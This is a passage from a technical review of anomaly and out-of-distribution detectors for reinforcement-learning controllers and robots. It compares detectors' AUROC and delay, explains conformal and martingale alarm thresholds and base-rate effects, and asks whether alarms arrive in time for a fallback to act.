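
Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM had the highest AUROC and the longest delay.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
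|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

(Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly a stretch of flight departs from the most similar stretch of normal flight.)

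A detector with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late, because the alarm depends on a particular threshold and AUROC does not. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score from a set of normal transitions, and most other detectors' thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores. PEDM's scores rose when a fault began, but usually stayed below its threshold until late in the flight. When every movement was too large, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, only slightly below PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. The time-series features would therefore be the better choice for someone who needs time to brake.

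A short delay can also be luck, because the delay is measured to the first alarm after the fault begins, even if that alarm would have gone off anyway. A detector that raises many false alarms can therefore look fast. Time-series features gave the earliest alarms when readings arrived late, after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC was 0.533, barely better than guessing. CUSUM was the quickest when only the main engine's effect changed, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

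These figures all come from one controller in one environment, and the researchers present them mainly to demonstrate their framework. The detectors could rank differently with another controller or environment.

### Comparing the same moment in two flights

Scores often drift during a normal flight. Prediction errors, for example, tend to rise towards the end, when the legs touch the ground. It would be simpler to calculate AUROC by comparing scores from before and after the fault in the same flight, but because the fault always begins at step 166, a detector whose score merely rises with time would then appear to find it.

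Mittag and colleagues checked for this by labelling entirely normal flights as faulty from step 166 onwards. Because there was no fault to detect, the AUROC should have been about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence reached 0.812, and PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM scored between 0.63 and 0.68.

The researchers therefore pair each faulty flight with a normal twin that starts from the same random seed, and compare scores at the same time step. For instance, the faulty flight's score at step 300 is part of a step-by-step comparison with the twin's scores after step 166, so drift common to both flights no longer helps a detector tell them apart. With this matching, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence falls from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's falls only from 0.935 to 0.874. Once a live fault has changed the course of the flight, the twins are matched only in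 time, so the comparison includes all the fault's consequences, such as a lander still hovering when its twin has landed.

### Fifteen detectors and a simpler winner

The same researchers ran a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, using the lunar lander, a two-link swinging arm, three simulated walking or running robots and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten controllers for each environment, so the results depend less on any single one.

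Their new detector, ACTI, uses two prediction models. The forward model gives the probability density $q_f$ of the next state, and the reverse model gives the density $q_r$ of the previous state when the next one is known. The detector subtracts one log-density from the other:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Some normal transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and the researchers hoped that subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty. The detector then measures how far $i_t$ lies from its usual value at the same time step in normal runs:

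$$z_t = \frac{\lvert i_t - \mu(t) \rvert}{\max(\sigma(t), \epsilon)}$$

Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $i_t$ over those runs, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$.

ACTI had the highest mean AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. Its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 12.8%, against 22.0% for PEDM. The AUROC gap was widest for the faintest faults, at 0.923 against 0.827. ACTI was also about 127 times faster to compute, at 1.7 microseconds per transition. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds, which in some environments is too long for a controller that issues a command every 10 milliseconds.

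The researchers also built ACTI-Forward, which drops the reverse model, the idea behind the project, and uses only $-\log q_f$, with the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC did not differ significantly from ACTI's. It raised alarms about two steps earlier and had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct. The researchers therefore recommend the forward-only version.

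Much of the improvement came from simpler steps. At a moderate fault strength, averaging over 20 time steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 but added about four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the normal value for its time step added 0.009. Giving the models the controller's command added 0.010 across all strengths. This last gain is probably small because these controllers nearly always issue the same command in the same state, so the state already provides most of the information. The same gain had appeared to be 0.09 in a pilot that used one controller and a before-and-after comparison. The drift was also widespread, with eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appearing to find faults in normal runs.

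PEDM's mean delay in this study was 12.5 steps, not significantly different from ACTI's 11.1. In the first study, PEDM averaged 115 steps even for the fault it detected fastest. The faults and environments differed between the two studies, but the threshold had also changed, to the 95th percentile of normal scores, and the new threshold probably explains much of the difference in delay. It raises an alarm on about one normal time step in twenty. If these false alarms were independent, one would occur by chance within about 20 steps of the start of any fault, on average. They tend to cluster, so the wait for a chance alarm would usually be longer, but some of the short delays still reflect a sensitive threshold more than a good score.

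The headline AUROC also covers only four faults: noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The researchers wanted faults whose strength they could control in all six environments, and they chose them before looking at any detector's results. Choosing in advance avoids favouring a detector, but the four faults exclude late readings and command-dependent changes, the two hardest on the lander. Where the researchers could test these two faults separately, results varied widely. ACTI reached only about 0.68 for late readings on the lander and in Breakout. For command-dependent changes it scored 0.89 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on the swinging arm.

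### Whether two statistics are enough

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, claim that most of this machinery is unnecessary. DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each sensor reading, and their detector computes two. One is the mean of the last ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest of the window:

$$k_t = c \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

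Here $x_1, \dots, x_w$ are the values in the window, and $c$ and $\sigma$ set the scale and sensitivity. The mean responds to a shift in level, and the similarity responds to a change in shape. An isolation forest for each reading turns the two numbers into a score. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The results support the claim when noise carries over between steps. On Cart-Pole with noisy observations, PEDM's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 and DEEDEE's from 0.84 to 0.96. Across 24 such tests on Cart-Pole and a simulated reaching arm, DEEDEE beat PEDM in 23 and DEXTER in 16.

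DEEDEE is worse than PEDM at detecting changes to the arm's commands and forces. When Aljaafari and colleagues severely scaled, offset or randomised the arm's commands, or pushed the arm with an outside force, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE does not use the command, so it cannot check whether a movement was the right response to one. The tests also compared moments before and after the fault within the same episode, so drift could have affected the scores. DEEDEE's two statistics seem to be enough to detect many sensor faults, but not every change in how a machine responds.

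### What injected faults leave untested

All of these comparisons use faults programmed into a simulator. For example, Mittag and colleagues imitate a heavier load or a slippery surface by enlarging the lander's movement and writing the result back into the simulation, but a real change in load would affect some movements more than others. Their larger study includes no real sensor noise, worn hardware or simultaneous faults, and every fault begins at a preset moment.

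Three of the four faults behind ACTI's main result were created by editing recordings, so the controller never reacted to the corrupted readings. The detectors scored each run after it had finished, even for faults introduced during the run. Nothing took over when a score crossed its threshold, so the experiments did not test whether an alarm would have prevented a crash.

Another difficulty is that developers can now tune detectors to these nine published faults. The ACTI paper recommends testing on families of faults that developers have not seen. Aljaafari and colleagues want benchmarks to include anomalies built to deceive a detector.

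## Setting the alarm threshold and what its guarantees cover

Engineers must choose the alarm threshold before they know what the detector will need to catch. They could tune it on injected faults, but it may then work badly for other faults. Instead, they usually run the frozen controller only in its normal environment, record the detector's scores and set the threshold near the top of their range. This lets them choose how often the detector interrupts normal operation, but not how often it catches a real problem.

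The runs used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to fit the detector. A prediction model makes smaller errors on transitions it has trained on, so a threshold based on those errors would be too low and cause extra false alarms in service. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* compares fifteen detectors, also with thresholds set on separate normal runs. Familiar data can only be used to measure alarms in familiar episodes, so "false alarm" means an alarm in a familiar episode until the discussion of base rates below.

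### The cost of a 1% rule

A common choice is the 99th percentile of the familiar scores, which 1% of familiar time steps exceed. A controller that runs at 10 steps per second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so the detector will flag about 360 of them even if nothing unusual happens. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step episode would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

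In practice, high scores tend to follow one another. The average stays at 360 flagged steps an hour, but those steps may fall in a few episodes or be spread over many. With 50-step episodes, anywhere from 1% to 50% of episodes could contain a false alarm. An operator therefore can't predict from a percentile of single-step scores how many journeys the detector will interrupt.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

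Conformal calibration solves this by treating a whole episode as one item. Engineers run the controller for $n$ familiar episodes, keep the highest score $M_i$ from each, and set the threshold at the largest of these. A new familiar episode then causes a false alarm only if its own highest score beats all $n$ earlier ones. If all $n+1$ episodes are alike in the statistical sense, each is equally likely to contain the highest score, so

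$$P\left(M_{n+1} > \max(M_1, \dots, M_n)\right) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 calibration episodes, the chance is at most 1%. The argument works for any scoring formula, even a poor one, and allows any dependence between steps within an episode.

"Alike" here means exchangeable. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines a sequence as exchangeable if its joint probability distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent episodes from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but a series of summer episodes followed by a winter one may violate it.

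The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers could have collected. A set of 99 episodes may happen to contain no demanding ones and give a threshold that is too low. For independent episodes, there is about a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 3%, since $0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting 999 episodes and using the tenth-highest $M_i$ as the threshold. The bound is still 1% ($10/1{,}000$), but the chance that the true rate exceeds 3% drops below one in 10,000. Lower bounds require more data, and a bound of one false alarm per million episodes would take 999,999 familiar episodes.

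The bound also applies only to the false-alarm rate averaged over all conditions. If fewer than 1% of familiar journeys take place on a wet floor, the detector could raise a false alarm on every wet-floor journey and still meet the 1% bound. An operator who needs the bound to hold on wet floors has to calibrate separately on wet-floor journeys.

If scores drift upwards during normal episodes, the highest score will usually occur near the end, and the resulting threshold may be too high to catch a moderate fault earlier in the episode. ACTI's time-step calibration corrects for this, but engineers must collect another set of normal runs to keep the calibration episodes comparable with new ones.

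### Why the bound says nothing about misses

A detector that ignores its input and outputs a random number at every step would still get a valid 1% false-alarm bound from conformal calibration, but it would catch only about 1% of dangerous episodes of the same length. The calibration uses no novel data, so it can't show whether novel situations score higher than familiar ones.

A test on airport images shows how much the two properties can differ. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a conformal detector trained and calibrated on images of aircraft and ground vehicles. The test set also included images of people as the unknown class. The AUROC was about 0.85, so if a familiar image were paired at random with an image of a person, the familiar one would score higher in about one in seven pairs. Calibration does not improve this, because moving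 the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

A bound on misses needs some assumption about how novel data differ from familiar data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that whether any algorithm can learn to detect novel data across many distributions depends on which distributions are allowed. For a controller in an open environment, engineers would have to justify ruling out some distributions for events they haven't yet seen.

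### Consecutive steps and the martingale test

Episode calibration controls the false-alarm rate for one episode at a time, but some machines run for weeks without a natural break. A sequential test instead accumulates evidence from step to step. It starts by turning each score into a p-value, the share of $n$ calibration scores that are at least as high:

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i : z_i \ge z_t\}}{n}$$

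A small p-value means an unusual score. In a martingale test, a notional gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that small p-values will be more common than they should be on familiar data. One simple betting rule multiplies the capital at each step by $0.5/\sqrt{p_t}$:

$$W_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p_j}}$$

A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that capital starting at 1 has at most a $1/b$ chance of *ever* reaching a level $b$. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) gives the example of an alarm level of 100, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. This is a far stronger guarantee than a 1% false-alarm rate per step. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row take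 the capital from 1 to 125 and raise the alarm. Six p-values of 0.04 in a row also raise it, though each is only mildly unusual.

The drawback is slower detection after a long quiet period, because the gambler loses money while everything is normal. Under this betting rule, 100 normal steps typically reduce the capital to about four billionths of its starting value. Reaching 100 then takes about 15 p-values of 0.01 instead of 3. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes a version that restarts the betting to react faster to late changes while keeping the false-alarm bound.

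Both versions need valid p-values, which consecutive readings from a moving machine rarely provide. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the martingale keeps growing on a time-correlated sequence even when all the inputs are familiar. One of their detectors therefore uses only the last 5, 10 or 20 camera frames, and they assume that frames so close together differ mainly by random noise. But their car starts at 90 km/h or more, so at 20 frames per second it covers more than 12 metres in ten frames. The frames would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration images. Ten nearly identical views of an unusual road sign would produce ten small p-values, although they amount to only one piece of evidence.

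The other detector generates several variations of each frame and calculates a p-value for each variation. The variations all come from the same frame, so they share its oddities. In one familiar episode, this detector's p-values fell as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the network reconstructed poorly.

### An emergency brake in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated emergency brake. A neural network estimates the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applies the brakes. The researchers trained the image network in light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, and counted an alarm as needed once the rain exceeded 20. The rain affected the images but not the tyres' grip. In one episode of heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped car.

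Across twelve detector settings, there were between 0 and 2 false alarms in 108 familiar episodes and no misses in 92 episodes with heavier rain. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, so these good results did not come from the conformal bound. The low false-alarm count is an experimental finding about one kind of change in one simulator. Even with zero false alarms in 108 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7% at 95% confidence.

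### How badly dependence breaks the bound

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how dependence between successive errors affects a martingale test's false-alarm rate. They studied forecasting models rather than controllers, but the statistical problem is the same. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so successive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values that determined their errors. They simulated 60 runs in which the model was correct and nothing changed, and set the alarm level at 20, for which Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to 5%, or about 3 runs in 60. The test raised an alarm in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast used fresh values, and in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

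When the researchers kept only every 96th score, the forecasts no longer overlapped and the bound held again in this simulation. On real data, the same step reduced the share of sequences with an alarm from 63–67% to 3–4%, although the researchers do not claim the bound applies there.

Detectors for learned controllers can have the same problem. If a detector averages the last 20 scores, successive averages share 19 of them. Keeping only every twentieth average would remove the overlap, but at 10 steps per second the detector would check only every two seconds. The averages could also still depend on each other because of the machine's motion.

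### Updates and slow drift

Updating a model after calibration also breaks the guarantee. Han and colleagues ran another simulation in which the data did not drift. In eleven versions, the forecasting system kept adjusting its estimate of the noise, and all eleven raised false alarms in every one of 60 runs because the scores rose while the estimate was still settling. The eight versions with a fixed noise estimate raised false alarms in only 1 to 3 runs.

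Updating can also hide a real change. When the researchers introduced a lasting change in the data, the adapting system's errors returned to normal within 96 steps, while the original frozen model's errors stayed high. This favours monitoring a learned controller with a frozen detector. If developers retrain the controller, it will visit different states, so they need new episodes from familiar conditions to recalibrate the threshold.

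Slow drift, such as gradual brake wear or the change of seasons, makes later episodes differ from the calibration episodes even if nobody updates anything. A martingale alarm then correctly signals that the data have changed, though the change may be harmless. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* leaves the response, such as retraining or recalibrating, as a separate design choice. This choice matters for a safety monitor because recalibrating on recent data would make the detector classify worn brakes as normal.

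### A guarantee of detection from familiar transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* claims a guaranteed detection rate, which is more than a bound on false alarms. Its detector uses five conditional autoencoders, networks that reconstruct the next state given the previous one. The researchers record the reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them from smallest to largest, and set the threshold a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when none of the five errors is below the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that it detects novel transitions at a rate of $1-\delta$.

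With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is at the 5th percentile of the familiar errors, so 95% of familiar errors are above it too. If the five networks erred independently, the detector would flag about 77% of familiar transitions ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). If their errors always rose and fell together, it would flag 95%. The researchers acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce the false positives.

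For a single network, the detection guarantee rests on the unproven assumption that novel transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as familiar ones. This can fail when an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar input well. Even if the assumption holds for each network, requiring all five to agree reduces the guaranteed detection rate to 75%. The calibration errors also come from consecutive steps, which are not exchangeable.

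The experiments do not show that the detector reaches its guaranteed rate at any particular $\delta$, because they report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875 across four simulated tasks, which is respectable and better than the results of the four rival detectors in the same tests.

### Testing for worse performance

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) obtains guarantees in both directions by redefining novelty. New environments count as novel only if the controller's expected cost is higher there than in training. The cost lies between 0 and 1. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, it is 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure.

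Their method needs an upper limit on the expected cost in training, which they get from a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, the developers choose a probability distribution over possible policies, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the developers draw one policy $\pi$ from it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost $C(\pi)$ over all training-like environments satisfies

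$$C(\pi) \le \bar{C} = C_S(\pi) + \sqrt{R}$$

Here $C_S(\pi)$ is the average cost in the training environments. The margin $\sqrt{R}$ shrinks with more of these environments and widens as the posterior moves away from the prior. Robotics researchers use such bounds to certify and train policies, according to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026).

In service, the robot tries $n$ new environments and records its average cost $C_{S'}$. The detector raises an alarm if

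$$C_{S'} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > \bar{C}$$

The square root allows for bad luck in a small sample, and the chance of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. For the mug-grasping policy, $\bar{C}$ was 0.10 with $\delta = 0.01$, so setting $\delta' = 0.04$ gives a false-alarm bound of 5%. With ten attempts, the average cost must exceed about 0.50 to trigger the alarm, which takes at least six failures. With three attempts, all three must fail. When a real arm was given bowls instead of mugs, three bowls were enough for detection. The bound applies to a number of attempts fixed in advance, and checking after every attempt creates more opportunities for a false alarm.

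Because the method measures performance, it ignores harmless changes. In one set of simulated obstacle courses, a drone did about as well as in training. Two detectors based on the policy network's outputs flagged 98.6% and 100% of the test batches, while Farid and colleagues' detectors flagged 0.1%. Their detectors also detected a wind of about 5 metres per second on a real drone, which was not visible in the depth images the policy used. But ten real flights through narrower gaps gave about 81% confidence that the environment was novel, short of the 95% needed for an alarm.

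The detector can declare an environment novel, within the training distribution, or unknown. The bound on misses limits only how often it wrongly declares a novel environment to be within the distribution, so an "unknown" verdict in a dangerous environment does not count as a miss. For the mug-grasping policy, with the same error rates as before, the detector would need at least 161 attempts without a failure before it could declare the environment to be within the distribution. An operator could treat every "unknown" as an alarm, but the 5% bound on false alarms would no longer apply.

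These guarantees assume that the robot encounters environments drawn independently from one distribution and can measure its own cost after each. The robot therefore has to incur a cost before it can count it as evidence. Dropping a few bowls does little harm, but for a fast vehicle the evidence may consist of collisions. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, which would make the guarantee depend on the predictions' accuracy in unfamiliar environments.

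### Two warranted alarms in a hundred

Even when a detector's error rates are known, most of its alarms can be false if danger is rare. Here, an alarm is false if the episode is safe. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the detector raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous episodes and 5% of safe ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 episodes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
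|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are warranted:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

About 2% of the alarms are warranted, which means some 53 false alarms for every warranted one. Experiments can hide this problem because they include so many abnormal episodes. Cai and Koutsoukos used 92 abnormal episodes and 108 normal ones. With that mix, about 94% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

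Whether 53 false alarms are too many depends on how much disruption each one causes. A delivery robot that slows down for a few seconds can tolerate more of them than one that waits for a technician. To make half of the alarms warranted without losing any detections, engineers would have to lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.095%. Conformal calibration can bound the rate at that level with 1,051 familiar episodes, but with the higher threshold the detector would probably miss more dangerous episodes.

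The conformal bound also does not cover episodes that are novel but harmless. Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detectors on a second simulated car, with lines painted on the road to mislead its controller. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, including 36 in which the car did not crash. If 1% of episodes in service were harmless novelties and the detector flagged every one, this would add 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 episodes. Only about 8% of alarms would then be warranted, even with the false-alarm rate on familiar episodes down to 0.095%.

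## Whether the alarm comes in time to act

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a warehouse vehicle is driving at 1.2 m/s towards an unfamiliar obstacle that its learned controller will not brake for. The fallback controller can slow the vehicle by 1.5 m/s every second, so it needs 0.48 m to stop. The alarm is therefore too late if the vehicle is already closer than that, which is less than 0.4 seconds away at its current speed.

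| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The obstacle comes into view, and the disturbance begins. |
| 1.0 s | The camera takes the first image that will score above the threshold. |
| 1.1 s | Sensing and scoring are finished, and the detector raises the alarm. |
| 1.3 s | The switch has transferred control, and the brakes take hold. |
| 1.6 s | This is the last moment at which braking still prevents the collision. |
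| 2.0 s | The vehicle hits the obstacle if nothing has intervened. |

The detection delay, from the start of the disturbance to the first alarm, is 1.1 seconds. The buffer time, from the alarm to the harmful event, is 0.9 seconds. The required buffer is the shortest buffer time with which the fallback controller can still prevent the harm. Here it is 0.6 seconds: 0.2 for switching and applying the brakes, and 0.4 for the stopping distance. The alarm is useful because the buffer time exceeds the required buffer. In general, every step from sensing to actuation has to finish before the last useful moment:

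$$t_{\text{reading}} + \delta_{\text{sense}} + \delta_{\text{score}} + \delta_{\text{decide}} + \delta_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{last}}$$

Here $t_{\text{reading}}$ is the time of the first reading that takes the score over the threshold, each $\delta$ is the duration of one step, and $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment at which the fallback still works.

The disturbance can change the deadline. With half the braking force, the vehicle needs 0.96 m to stop, and the last useful moment comes earlier, at 1.2 seconds, so the same alarm is now too late. Detection delays alone, such as those Mittag and colleagues measured on the lunar lander, are therefore not enough to determine whether an alarm comes in time.

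### A robot arm and five disturbances

Haider and colleagues measured the buffer time and the required buffer on a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm must pick up a box from a table and move it to a target position. At each step, the controller receives 25 numbers that describe the target and the position and motion of the box and gripper, and it returns four that set the gripper's movement. The researchers trained the controller for 3 million steps and then froze it. In 100 undisturbed episodes, it succeeded 99 times and never caused a critical event, which they defined as the box falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

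They then ran the frozen controller for 100 episodes under each of five disturbances that were not in its training. For every episode with a critical drop, they worked out whether a fallback that only holds the arm still could have prevented the drop.

| Disturbance | Box reached target | Critical drops | Preventable by holding still | Average required buffer (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
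| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |
| Total | 285 | 198 | 151 | |

With the heavy box, the arm succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes and dropped the box in 30, so in at least 12 episodes it dropped the box and still delivered it. If a monitor predicted only whether the task would succeed, a correct prediction would not raise an alarm in those episodes.

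To find the last moment when intervening would help, the researchers recreated the exact starting conditions of each failed episode. They then worked backwards from the drop one step at a time, replacing the learned controller with the motionless fallback, until they found a step where the switch prevented a critical drop. The required buffer is the number of steps between that step and the original drop. The simulated fallback takes over instantly, but a real arm would need extra time for the switch.

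Holding still could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops (76%). Even perfect detection would not have prevented the other 47. Of these, 41 involved the moving box, probably because it keeps moving when the arm stops and can go over the edge of the table.

### Two evaluations of the same detectors

Haider and colleagues compared three detectors, each using 100 undisturbed episodes as training data. The first measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training state. The second is an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead. The third is PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the effect of each command.

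The first evaluation uses AUROC, counting every step of a disturbed episode as novel and every step of an undisturbed one as familiar.

For the second evaluation, the researchers set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from separate undisturbed episodes. A detection counts only if the alarm comes before the last useful moment. Among disturbed episodes without a critical drop, the share that triggered an alarm matches the published false-alarm rates. Each cell below lists results for nearest-neighbour distance, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order.

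| Disturbance | AUROC for spotting the disturbance | Drops with a timely alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.94, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.43 | 0.40, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.58, 0.69, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83, 0.73, 0.77 | 0.92, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.52 |
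| Moving box | 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.81 |

The three detectors have almost the same AUROC but differ considerably in how often they raise the alarm in time. With the sphere, all three had an AUROC of at least 0.97, but nearest-neighbour distance and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the sphere had fallen.

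The false-alarm rates are high, but every episode behind them was disturbed, so even a perfect novelty detector would score 1.00. The rates reflect how often a real novelty passed without a critical drop, which happened in 302 of the 500 disturbed episodes. Without undisturbed episodes, they can't be used to estimate how often the detectors would interrupt undisturbed work.

The rates of timely alarms also appear to be shares of all critical drops, including those that holding still could not have prevented. If so, the highest possible rate for the moving box is 27 out of 68, or 0.40. The LSTM's 0.32 corresponds to timely alarms for 22 of the 27 preventable drops, so the fallback limited prevention more than the detector did. For the heavy box, detection was the limit, because holding still could have prevented all 30 drops but PEDM, the best detector, was in time for only 13. Across all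 five disturbances, PEDM's rates correspond to timely alarms for about 122 of the 151 preventable drops, compared with 108 for the LSTM and 90 for nearest-neighbour distance.

### Disturbances that appear only on contact

The controller's readings don't include the box's weight, so no scoring formula can distinguish a heavy box from an ordinary one before the lift. A sphere can also look normal until the gripper touches it. PEDM had an advantage on these two disturbances because it models the effects of commands. Nearest-neighbour distance raised the alarm in time for 11 of the 12 drops with a box near the edge, a position that is unusual from the first reading.

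This limit also lowers the AUROC. If a share $q$ of the disturbed steps comes before contact and looks exactly like normal operation, even an ideal detector can only guess on those steps, and its AUROC cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

For example, if 44% of the heavy-box steps came before the lift, the maximum AUROC would be 0.78, which is what PEDM scored. A good detector can therefore get a mediocre AUROC when there is nothing to detect for much of the episode.

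The time left after contact may be short. The fallback had to take control an average of 19 steps before a heavy box fell, so the evidence from the lift has to raise the score above the threshold before then. Engineers could gain time with a sensor that weighs the box earlier. They could also make the arm lift every box by a centimetre and pause, so the first contact happens where a drop does no harm.

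### Limits of the robot-arm experiment

The experiment covers one controller on one simulated task, with exact readings and disturbances that last for the whole episode. Some counts are small, such as 11 timely alarms out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.6. The detectors are also older. ACTI has since outscored PEDM on other simulated tasks, but those tests had no fallback.

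Holding still is a very simple fallback, and one that lowered the box gently might rescue more episodes or allow a later alarm. The replay steps backward from the drop and ends at the first step where holding still works. It doesn't test whether holding still from an earlier step would also work. If the arm froze before gripping a moving box, the box might slide off the table, so some alarms counted as timely may have come too early to help.

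### How early newer monitors raise the alarm

Most of the studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure warning time concern vision-language-action policies, the instruction-following kind that Bhardwaj and colleagues monitored. Many of the monitors in these studies predict failure instead of detecting novelty. Their alarms must also come in time to act, but the studies don't repeat Haider and colleagues' test with better novelty detectors.

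Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the detection times of five failure monitors in simulation. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, each monitor had caught at most 11% of failures a quarter of the way through the episode and between 8% and 37% by halfway. The first detection came, on average, 53% to 75% of the way through, depending on the monitor. These figures don't measure whether anyone could still have prevented the failure when the alarm came.

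On a real robot, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. But the operator typically stopped the arm about two seconds after the failure began, so the alarms probably came around the start of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports alarms slightly before the failure began, while the simpler version of the SAFE monitor was late in three of four settings. A language model marked when each failure began, so small differences in timing are uncertain.

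Long warning times can be misleading when a monitor raises many alarms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports lead times of 375 to 430 steps in tests where the camera view was partly blocked and the robot responded to each warning with a dummy action. However, the monitors with a reported count issued six or seven warnings per episode, and their AUROC was only about 0.6. A monitor that warns this often will usually have warned well before any failure, even if its warnings are unrelated to the failure.

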